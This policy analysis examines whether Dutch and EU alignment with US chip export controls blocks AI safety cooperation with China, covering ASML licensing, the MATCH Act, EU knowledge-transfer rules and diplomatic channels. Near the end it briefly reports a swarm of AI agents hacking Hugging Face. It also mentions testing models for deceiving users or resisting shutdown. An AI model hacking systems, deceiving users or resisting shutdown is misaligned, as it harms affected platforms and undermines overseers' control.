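# Whether EU alignment with US chip export controls precludes AI safety cooperation with China

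## What do Dutch and EU chip controls restrict, and how closely do they follow Washington?

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. Since 2023 the Netherlands has applied them to advanced chipmaking machines, under American pressure and with China as the main concern. The Dutch rules are unusually important because one Dutch company, ASML, dominates lithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Over the same period, the European Union has developed an "economic security" policy to limit risky dependence on other countries and the leakage of sensitive technology.

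Many leading AI developers are Chinese, so European governments also have a reason to work with China on AI safety. Such cooperation means joint work or exchange on preventing serious harm from AI, such as sharing test methods, reporting incidents or agreeing on limits. Some people argue that Europe rules out this cooperation if it follows Washington's chip controls.

"Preclude" can mean three things here. The law might forbid cooperation, so that a researcher in Delft who emails a test method to Beijing commits an offence. Either side might refuse to cooperate, with China declining to discuss safety with governments that deny it chipmaking machines, or European governments deciding that the talks are unwise. Or cooperation might go ahead but achieve less, because the participants trust each other less and share less. The legal claim is the easiest to check, since the rules are public. A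 refusal would show in the diplomatic record. A loss of quality is hard to observe, because nobody can see the exchange that would have happened without the controls.

### From a lithography machine to an AI model

Chips with smaller transistors provide more compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The minimum transistor size depends heavily on the wavelength of the light used to print them. The newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, print at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines use 193 nanometres and print through a film of water, which sharpens the image.

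A chipmaker without EUV can still produce fine patterns through multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, and the errors compound. If a chip had 20 critical layers and each pass left 98% of chips sound (the numbers are invented), about 67% of chips would be sound with one pass per layer and about 20% with four.

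ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that Chinese firms would reach the 7, 5 and eventually 3-nanometre generations of chips with DUV machines, but with ever-worse yields that make no economic sense, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. China had already reached 7 nanometres by then. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) points to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023, which ran on a 7-nanometre chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made without ASML's best equipment. So the controls affect how many good chips China can make, and at what cost, more than whether it can make any.

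The controls also take time to affect China's supply of compute. Refusing a licence for a machine removes no compute that day, because the machine would have had to be installed and tuned before the factory could make wafers with it, and a developer would then have had to fill a data centre with the finished chips before training anything on them. Machines already in China keep running as long as someone supplies parts and engineers. Servicing has therefore become a dispute of its own, since restricting it can reduce what a factory produces now, whereas restricting sales holds back its future growth.

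### The Dutch measures, 2019 to 2025

The oldest measure covers EUV machines, which need a licence to leave the EU. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not granted one for China, partly because of American persuasion. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in 2024 for CEPA, a Washington think tank, mentions a classified report that US officials reportedly shared with the Dutch to win them over.

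In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for immersion DUV machines as well, from ASML's NXT:2000 series upwards, and ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect those machines from 2024 onwards. CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a set of translations from a Washington research institute, describes a rule that covers equipment based on its technology or performance. The criteria do not mention China, although everyone involved understood that the rule would affect Chinese customers.

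A month later Washington went further on its own, restricting two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contain some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what had become of Dutch sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with two licensing systems. The Dutch government resolved this in September 2024 by requiring its own licence for both models and adopting the American wording in the relevant passages. Reuters described the move as both retaking control from Washington and aligning with it.

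A smaller extension in April 2025 covered what the trade ministry called a "very limited" number of technologies, such as equipment that finds tiny defects in wafers. Meijer and Sterling report in *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* that ASML expected no effect beyond what it had included in its guidance the previous December, when Washington tightened its own rules.

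In a March 2023 letter to parliament, the Dutch government gave three aims for the controls: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as foreign weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and to preserve the Dutch technological lead. AI safety is not among them. Reinette Klever, the trade minister in 2024, said that extending the controls was "for our safety", but the Dutch word *veiligheid* means both safety and security, and she was talking about national security. The Dutch government therefore does not defend the controls as a way to reduce the dangers of AI itself.

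### Who decides in Europe

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) sets a common list of goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the Union. The authorities of the exporter's own country, rather than an EU body, grant or refuse each licence. A member state may also add items to control on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did with its 2023 rule.

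Arcesati called EU controls narrower than American ones and noted that member states interpret them differently. Spain and France added national controls on quantum technology in 2023 and 2024, while others had none. The EU has no equivalent of the US Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that the US government considers a security concern.

The EU has since narrowed the gap. Most new entries on its control list used to come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international forum where Russia, a member, had been blocking additions. In 2025 the Commission updated the EU list anyway, adding items that many member states had already agreed to control. The update took effect that November and covers more chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and advanced computing chips. The whole EU now shares one list for those items, although twenty-seven national authorities still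 apply it.

The EU's economic security documents have much less legal force than the export controls. The European Economic Security Strategy of June 2023 called for joint assessments of risks, including leaks of sensitive technology abroad. A Commission recommendation that October named AI and advanced semiconductors among the four technologies to assess first. In 2024 the Council, where the member governments sit, recommended that universities and funders weigh security risks before entering foreign partnerships, and in December 2025 the Commission set out how it meant to use its economic security tools together. None of these texts requires a licence for talking to Chinese AI researchers, though they could lead a cautious university to decline by choice.

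### How far the alignment goes

"Alignment" fairly describes the result on lithography, where the Netherlands moved under American pressure, in the same direction each time, and copied American text in 2024. The term fits the EU as a whole poorly. Calcara and Meyers find no clear, unified EU position on China, and they list the differences between member states among the barriers to working with Washington on AI.

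Even the Dutch rules leave gaps that annoy American politicians. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the US House Select Committee on China, complained that ASML planned to ship another model, the 1965i, to China by the end of the year. In a letter summarised in the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he asked for limits on the machine at least as strict as those on the more capable 1980i. Two months later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, alleged that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it.

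It is also unclear what the Netherlands is supposed to align with, because American policy on finished AI chips has changed direction repeatedly. According to Calcara and Meyers, Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and then allowed them again, apparently as part of a deal over rare earth metals. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee. A Dutch minister facing demands to give up sales of DUV machines can reasonably wonder why Washington was licensing sales of the chips, since a Chinese developer can use an H200 within weeks, while a DUV machine yields compute only after years of work.

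### The MATCH Act

The dispute escalated over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill of April 2026 that would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Such a law is extraterritorial, meaning that one country applies it to companies or goods in another. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do, and its original version would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China.

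China accounted for €27 billion of ASML's revenue over three years, between 26 and 36 percent of the total, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The company expects that share to fall to around 20 percent in 2026. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

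The Dutch government has fought the bill all year. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June and said afterwards that export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction". In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and that the cabinet was working with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The lower house then called on Congress not to adopt the bill "in this form" (ANP, 2026, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*).

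The Dutch government still wants export controls, and its objection is mostly that it should decide on them itself. Sjoerdsma stressed in June that the Netherlands already works closely with the United States to keep technology out of the wrong hands, and does so without coercion. That same month the Netherlands joined a US-led chip pact, although Calcara and Meyers had found it hesitant in April about Pax Silica, an American initiative that sidelined the EU.

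Congress was close to passing the bill as of 7 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By then, negotiators had softened the servicing clause from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. The Saudi business daily الاقتصادية, in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), adds that American officials would have to negotiate with key allies before imposing controls across borders. Beijing had denounced the plan in July, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces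 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington again in the week of 7 December for what The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called a last-minute effort.

The outcome also matters for cooperation with China. As long as the Dutch government issues the licences, it can in principle tighten or relax licensing for its own diplomatic reasons. If the MATCH Act passes and Washington enforces it, Beijing would still blame the Netherlands for restrictions that the Dutch government could no longer lift.

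### What the rules say about sharing knowledge

Export controls cover knowledge as well as machines, and any legal bar on AI safety cooperation would have to come from the controls on knowledge. Under the EU regulation, emailing controlled technology to someone outside the Union is an export. So is putting it on a server they can open or describing it to them over the telephone, which means a video call between Amsterdam and Shanghai can be an export.

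The definition of controlled technology is much narrower. It covers information "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, which the regulation limits to the knowledge peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. For a lithography machine, that might be how its optics achieve their precision. The controls exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not at a practical goal. The Dutch national rule treats software and technology for the machines it covers in much the same way.

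The EU control list has no entry for AI models as such or for methods of evaluating them. A method for testing whether a model deceives its users or resists being switched off also contains no instructions for building a lithography machine or an advanced chip. A European institute can therefore share such a method with a Chinese one without a licence, even before publication. A lot of safety testing has an obvious practical aim and might not qualify for the basic research exemption, but the institute does not need that exemption here. This conclusion rests on the wording of the rules rather than a court ruling on AI safety work, but the wording leaves little doubt in ordinary cases.

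The difficult cases arise when a safety test contains something dangerous in its own right:

| What a European team might send to a Chinese one | Does it need an EU licence? |
| --- | --- |
| A published paper on testing AI models | No |
| An unpublished method for detecting deception by a model | No |
| Attack tools from a test of a model's hacking ability | Possibly: the list covers some software for delivering and controlling intrusions |
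| Unpublished detail on producing a listed pathogen, from a test of biological risk | Usually yes |
| AI chips above the listed performance, for a shared test facility | Yes, since November 2025 |
| Unpublished design knowledge for such chips or for controlled lithography machines | Yes |

Unlisted items can also need a licence if the authorities believe they could be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. The embargo rule is hard to apply to China because the EU's arms embargo against it is non-binding and, as Arcesati points out, each member state interprets it in its own way. Dutch and Italian authorities might therefore disagree on whether a European team needs a licence to send test software to a Chinese institute with military ties.

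The row on chip design could matter most in the long run. Some proposals for international limits on AI would have each country verify the other's use of compute through mechanisms built into the chips. Engineers from both sides might then need to share detailed knowledge of how advanced chips work, which the list covers. The Dutch authorities could license such an exchange. For American designs, such as Nvidia's, Washington would also have to agree.

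## Have the controls stopped Europe and China talking about AI safety?

EU law does not require licences for most safety work, so European governments could have exchanged test methods with China throughout the years of chip controls. They have done very little of this, at least in public. They have signed statements with China that mention AI safety, and officials have raised the subject at a few meetings, but no European government body outside Britain appears to have done technical safety work with a Chinese one. The controls have therefore not ended contact, but contact is limited, and it is hard to say how much of that is due to the controls.

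### The Dutch-Chinese declaration

The most direct evidence is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026), which covers both export controls and AI safety. The two governments agreed it in Beijing on 25 November 2026, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. The Netherlands denies China chipmaking machines, so it should be among the first to notice if Beijing refused on principle to discuss AI safety with governments that do so. In the declaration, the two governments "reaffirmed the importance of the bilateral export control consultations". They also recognise a need for international cooperation on AI, note each other's contributions to discussions on AI safety and "welcome further exchange on this topic".

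Much of the declaration repeats an earlier one. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the Netherlands Reach Six Common Understandings During Foreign Ministers' Talks* (2025) lists six points on trade, the United Nations, climate and similar matters that Wang Yi and Berendsen's predecessor, Caspar Veldkamp, agreed in May 2025. Both texts promise continued communication about semiconductor technology through existing channels. The 2025 text mentions neither AI nor export control consultations. The consultations may well be older, since the two sides "reaffirmed" them in 2026, but the mention of AI is new. They added it while the Dutch controls were in force and Congress was considering a law to make those controls stricter.

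The declaration creates no body to discuss AI safety, sets no date for a first exchange and names no technical task. The two governments made firmer commitments on other subjects, agreeing to hold "structural bilateral consultations" on multilateral affairs and separate consultations on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. On AI safety, they only welcomed more exchange. The declaration is good evidence against a blanket Chinese refusal to discuss AI safety, but weak evidence of cooperation, because welcoming exchange commits neither government to anything.

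### Meetings between the EU and China

The High-level Digital Dialogue is the closest thing the EU has to a regular channel with China on AI. It met in Beijing in September 2023, the same month the Netherlands began requiring export licences for immersion DUV machines. Reuters' *China and EU hold talks on AI, cross-border data flow* described it as the first meeting in three years, held amid a dispute over an EU investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric vehicles.

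According to the European Commission, the agenda covered AI, platform regulation, research, industrial data flows and the safety of products sold online. The Commission's vice-president, Věra Jourová, brought up "extreme risks". The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reports that she wanted to engage China in designing multilateral rules for AI despite the two sides' very different approaches. She also raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang. So a senior European official discussed severe AI risk with a Chinese vice-premier just as the new Dutch controls began, though it was one topic among many.

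China cancelled a further ministerial meeting, due in Beijing on 23 June 2026, at short notice, along with a visit by a senior EU diplomat. The Financial Times' *China cancels high-level meetings with EU* says China gave no reason. The article describes growing tension over Chinese exports to Europe, an EU bill that would keep some Chinese products out of public contracts, plans to exclude companies such as Huawei from telecoms networks, and three new anti-dumping investigations. It does not mention the Dutch lithography controls.

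The Commission said that it was rescheduling the talks. Bermingham reported in *Have trade tensions scuppered EU-China talks ahead of tough Brussels decisions?* that there was no immediate new date, and the meeting does not appear to have taken place since. This is the clearest case of either side withdrawing from a meeting where AI might have come up, and the most likely cause is trade. One weakness of the arrangement is that AI belongs to a broad digital dialogue, so a dispute over solar equipment or car imports can also stop talks on AI safety.

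Trade talks resumed almost at once. On 29 June the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, opened a new series of trade and investment consultations in Brussels. Their *Joint press statement by Commissioner Šefčovič and Minister Wang* (2026) gives the aim as a more stable and balanced relationship. None of the consultations' four working groups covers AI safety. They cover the trade balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization, as Ng (2026) reported in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*.

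The export control group has already produced some results. At a second ministerial meeting in October, the two sides reached an understanding on notifying each other before adding items to their control lists, and the EU promised to work with member states to resolve priority licensing cases. They also scheduled a video meeting for January 2027 and a third full meeting for March. These details come from the Chinese commerce ministry's account, as reported in Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026), which does not mention AI safety.

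European and Chinese officials thus have a standing arrangement for discussing export controls but no comparable one for AI safety. The existence of that arrangement weakens the claim that controls make conversation impossible. One likely reason AI safety has no equivalent is that export controls create urgent problems, such as a company waiting for a licence, while a discussion of AI risk can be postponed without any company losing an order.

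Other channels have survived. The EU and China held their seventeenth Economic and Financial Dialogue in November 2026, where they discussed macroeconomic policy and the G20, according to Xinhua's *China, EU hold 17th economic, financial dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Their digital dialogue in September 2023 was only the second.

Leaders have discussed AI safety little either. The EU-China summit of July 2025 marked fifty years of diplomatic relations, and its joint statement dealt with climate change. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026), EU leaders held their own first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, joined by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral.

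Before the Dublin summit, António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' meetings, listed international cooperation on AI governance among its aims, alongside competitiveness and less dependence on foreign technology (The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026). He repeated the point afterwards and said the EU would return to AI in February 2027. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports these remarks and mentions no plan to approach China, though a Chinese state agency would have had good reason to report one.

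### Nordic governments, advisory councils and world summits

Some member states have gone a little further than Brussels. Wang Yi toured Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway in early July 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the four had agreed to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance and explore shared rules. This is China's account, reported in Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026), and "governance" can cover much more than safety. Still, the four governments are not known for being soft on China. Bermingham (2026), in *China to test whether transatlantic turmoil can soften Europe’s Nordic hawks*, called the trip rare and described it as an attempt to gauge their commitment to the EU's hardening line.

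The most pointed language about safety comes from people with little power. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, advises the EU institutions but cannot commit them to anything. In September 2026 it met its Chinese counterpart in Hangzhou for their 21st round table. Luka Bogdan, a European member, warned that the consequences would be incalculable if AI got out of control. Miao Wei, a member of a Chinese political advisory body, called for more research on safety risks. Much of the rest of the discussion concerned jobs, according to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (Wang, 2026), an article for a Chinese state website. One European trade unionist even named chip production as a possible field for cooperation.

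Europe and China also meet in larger gatherings. At the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023, China, the European Commission and several member states, including the Netherlands, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit took place two months after the Dutch rule on DUV machines took effect. Its statement about danger is stronger than anything in the 2026 declaration.

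China also attended the Paris summit of February 2025, and the Commission sent a vice-president to the next one, in New Delhi a year later. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. All UN members could attend, and more than 170 countries did, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A meeting that large is useful for agreeing on general principles, but two laboratories would be unlikely to use it to compare test results.

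### Technical work

The natural European partner for technical work would be the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act. Rebecca Arcesati surveyed the field in December 2025 in a chapter of *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (di Carlo, 2025), a collection by European and Chinese think tanks. She describes no working contact between the AI Office and a Chinese counterpart. She recommends that the office study advanced Chinese models and hold exchanges with companies such as DeepSeek, which suggests that no well-developed relationship existed. Quiet contacts may exist, or may have begun since, but there is no public evidence of them.

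Britain has gone further. Arcesati says that Britain's AI Security Institute has held exchanges with Chinese counterparts, and that British institutions have led much of the European engagement on AI safety. Britain is a close American ally, so closeness to Washington does not by itself prevent such contact. The comparison is imperfect because Britain has left the EU and has no company like ASML, whose restricted exports have angered Beijing.

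Scientists have also kept talking through Track 2 dialogues, in which influential people meet without representing their governments. European and Chinese participants have met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety and through a series run by the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Arcesati thinks that these expert channels are the most workable way forward and that major agreements between the EU and China on AI governance are out of reach. According to the same chapter, the experts rarely influence policy.

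European and Chinese researchers work together far more on ordinary AI research. *AI entanglements*, a 2023 report from MERICS, Arcesati's institute, counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors at both European and Chinese institutions. Almost half involved Britain. This work came more from individual researchers than from formal partnerships between institutions, so university groups could be doing some joint safety research without any government announcing it. However, 16,386 of the papers had co-authors at Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties to, which helps explain why European governments became nervous about research with China in general.

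### What else could explain the thin results

That nervousness now affects the funding rules too. Chinese institutions used to join projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, with their own money. The 2026–27 round effectively excludes them from some key areas, according to Bartsch and Wessling (2026) in *Fragmented Europe*, a study by think tanks in 22 countries. Arcesati's *EU* (2026), a chapter of the same study, describes exclusion from large parts of the programme. Horizon would be an obvious way to fund a joint European-Chinese project on testing AI models, so where the exclusion applies, it affects technical work more directly than a licence requirement for lithography machines does. The exclusion cannot explain why so little happened before 2026.

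The EU also prefers other partners to China on AI. MERICS noted in 2023 that the EU put liberal democracies first in AI regulation, standards and research. Two years later, in di Carlo's volume, Arcesati wrote that people often viewed AI engagement with China as taboo, and that the Commission framed its cooperation with democracies in opposition to authoritarian uses of AI. The EU and Japan held the fourth meeting of their Digital Partnership Council in May 2026 and agreed on new steps in AI research and regulation, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU and Japan deepen cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* (2026). Europe.Table's *Digital partnership* (2025) reports a second such meeting with Singapore, which also covered AI. One party has governed Singapore since independence, so the EU's preference probably depends as much on trust as on democracy.

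Russia's war against Ukraine has damaged that trust. Bartsch and Wessling name Beijing's pro-Russian stance as one reason Finnish businesses and citizens have become more critical of Chinese technology. But the war has not made every government unwilling to talk. According to China, Finland is one of the four countries that agreed to more dialogue on AI governance.

Member states also disagree about China, which makes a common EU initiative difficult. Ng reports that all 27 worry about the trade imbalance, but they differ on how to respond. Germany, for example, opposed the tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024. These disagreements may be why the Dutch and the Nordic governments have texts or understandings on AI with Beijing while the EU has none. Limited capacity is another obstacle. Arcesati found that the AI Office lacks the money and organisation of its British equivalent, and that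 European institutions have too few people who know China well.

One obstacle does come from a different part of the American controls. The US Entity List includes the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, and Arcesati suggests that this may discourage Europeans from working with it. If so, the reason is probably caution, since a university that depends on American suppliers or grants might decide that the partnership is not worth the trouble. This is plausible, but Arcesati gives no example of a safety project that the listing stopped. Arcesati also expects European agencies to hold back because joint testing could show the other side how to misuse a model or where a rival's systems are vulnerable, a concern unrelated to chips.

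The timing of events does not show which of these causes matters most. The Dutch rule on DUV machines and the electric vehicle dispute both date from September 2023, when the war was already in its second year, so any of the three could explain a decline in contact after that month. It is also unclear whether contact declined. The digital dialogue had already gone three years without a meeting, and joint statements about AI risk became more common after 2023, probably because AI had become far more capable. It would help to see what happened when a European government relaxed its controls, but the Dutch have only tightened theirs.

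If chip controls were the main obstacle, the Netherlands should have less contact with China on AI safety than its neighbours do, but the November declaration suggests that it has at least as much. This is only one case, and China may be seeking closer ties with the Netherlands because it wants the controls relaxed.

European governments restrict exports of chipmaking machines and exclude Chinese institutions from research programmes for much the same reason, a fear of strengthening a rival's military and industry. Controls and thin cooperation would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the controls had no effect on cooperation. If the Netherlands dropped its licence requirement, Chinese institutes would still be ineligible for parts of Horizon, and the AI Office would still have to decide whether it trusted them with its tests.

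## Does China make AI safety talks depend on chips?

China could itself block cooperation by refusing to discuss AI safety until it gets the chips and machines it wants. Diplomats call it linkage when a country makes progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Chinese officials have complained about chip controls during AI talks at least once. But in September 2026 China agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, days after American negotiators kept chip controls off the agenda. Most of the evidence on linkage comes from dealings between Beijing and Washington, so conclusions about Europe are partly inferred.

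### Beijing's replies to the Dutch controls

China's commerce ministry mostly blames the United States for Dutch export controls. When the Dutch government extended its export licensing requirements to two older ASML machine models in September 2024, the ministry said it was "dissatisfied". Reuters' *China blames US 'coercion' for new Dutch export controls on ASML* reports that the ministry accused Washington of coercing "certain countries" into tighter controls to maintain its "global hegemony". The ministry asked the Dutch not to abuse export controls and to safeguard the "common interests" of Chinese and Dutch companies. Reuters reported no threat against the Netherlands and no mention of AI.

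The ministry was sharper in April 2026 about the proposed MATCH Act. It warned that the law would seriously disrupt international trade and that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry didn't say whom it would target. The United States is the obvious target, but ASML could be hit too, because it would be the company withholding machines and repairs from Chinese factories.

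Chinese academics quoted in state media do even more to excuse the Dutch government. Jian Junbo of Fudan University told Ma that Washington's China policy was "backfiring on Europe". *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Cui Hongjian of Beijing Foreign Studies University attributed earlier Dutch decisions on chips to US-China tension and thought the new Dutch government wanted normal relations. Both articles appeared in the Global Times in a week when Dutch ministers were fighting the American bill, and the newspaper had good reason to pick scholars who would encourage them. The quotes are therefore better evidence of the tone Beijing wanted to set than of what Chinese scholars think.

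Zhang also writes that Dutch alignment with Washington had led to "cool political exchanges". If that is right, the controls may have harmed contact in general, even if China never made talks conditional on them.

China can also raise lithography with the Dutch in the two governments' export control dialogue. They held its ninth meeting in Shenzhen on 5 November 2026, less than three weeks before their declaration. Chinese diplomats therefore don't need a meeting on AI safety to complain about a refused licence.

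### Geneva, May 2024

The best evidence that China ties AI safety talks to chips comes from the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the United States sent technical experts who set out the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. McGuire now argues for much tighter chip controls, and this account of the talks helps that argument.

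A commentary in The Diplomat, written soon after the talks, supports part of the story. It says initial statements suggested that Beijing had voiced frustration over the chip controls, while the Americans had reportedly raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. The commentary relies on public information rather than a participant's account. The complaint itself is therefore fairly well supported, but the unflattering contrast between the two delegations depends on McGuire's account. The Diplomat also notes that Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods on the day of the talks, including a quadrupled duty on electric vehicles. That probably didn't help the mood.

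Complaining about chip controls is also much weaker than making talks depend on their removal. Later in 2024, the US and China agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had been silent on that point at the Geneva talks in May, so it shifted its position while the chip controls were still in place. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably a special case, because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

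No second round followed for more than two years. McGuire says that Beijing had long sought an AI safety dialogue, which makes it less likely that the gap was a Chinese protest about chips. The United States also changed presidents during that time. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable but blames neither side.

### Fear of containment

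Some Chinese commentators worry that safety will become another reason to deny China chips, rather than seeing it as something to trade for them. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the 2026 talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, traces this fear to Washington's habit of citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

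Xi Jinping made the point more mildly in July 2026, when he called for AI to stay under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Posts on a broadcaster's social media account aren't official Chinese policy, but the president's remarks show that he shares the concern.

In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development for safety reasons and for cooperating with China, but also urged Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same week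 that the two countries should go ahead and build up dialogue on AI.

Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is the most specific Chinese request about controls, and it would leave every existing control in place. Xiao also concedes that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

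Language also makes talks harder. SCSP, an American think tank, points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. It also describes an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, whose list of AI risks starts with threats to political order. Chen's remedies include stronger Party leadership and more domestic technological capacity. When a European official proposes work on "AI safety", the official may mean preventing AI systems from escaping human control, while a Chinese counterpart is thinking about censorship. Removing chip controls would not resolve that difference.

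### The talks of 2026

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new AI dialogue, but that few details had emerged by July. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes new doubts about the talks in early September, after a report on the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The talks still went ahead in New York on 20 September.

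There the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on chipmaking equipment such as ASML's. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. If China had a firm policy of making AI safety talks depend on chips, we would expect it to have applied that policy here.

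After Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents, and Chinese state media confirmed it the next day, according to Euractiv's *China und die USA wollen nach dem Gipfeltreffen einen „Kommunikationskanal“*. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi offered at the meeting to continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. He also said the two countries should "not guard against each other", which may be a criticism of the export controls, but the passages Stan (2026) quotes in *‘Always under human control’* contain no condition about chips.

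Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the two countries would use the new dialogue to share testing methods as well as set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. So the US has a more developed official channel with China on AI safety than the EU does, even though it has the strictest chip controls. Part of the reason is surely that China cares more about American AI than about European AI. Still, the US channel is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing refuses to discuss safety with any government that restricts its access to chips.

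### Why 2026 is not a clean test

The US loosened its chip controls while the talks developed. In January 2026 it allowed some of the H200 sales to China that Trump had announced the month before. Beijing may have taken this as a sign that good relations would bring more chips, and may have agreed to talk partly for that reason. But *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the licensed chips were still not shipping in September.

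Washington then tightened other rules. On 19 November, the day Euronews reported Xi's call for cooperation, it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. If China lets the new dialogue lapse in protest, that will become clear only over the coming months.

According to Chow, concern about AI itself also rose in both countries after Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. China might have agreed to talk because these events frightened its leaders more than the chip controls angered them. If so, it could again make talks depend on chips when its leaders are less afraid of AI.

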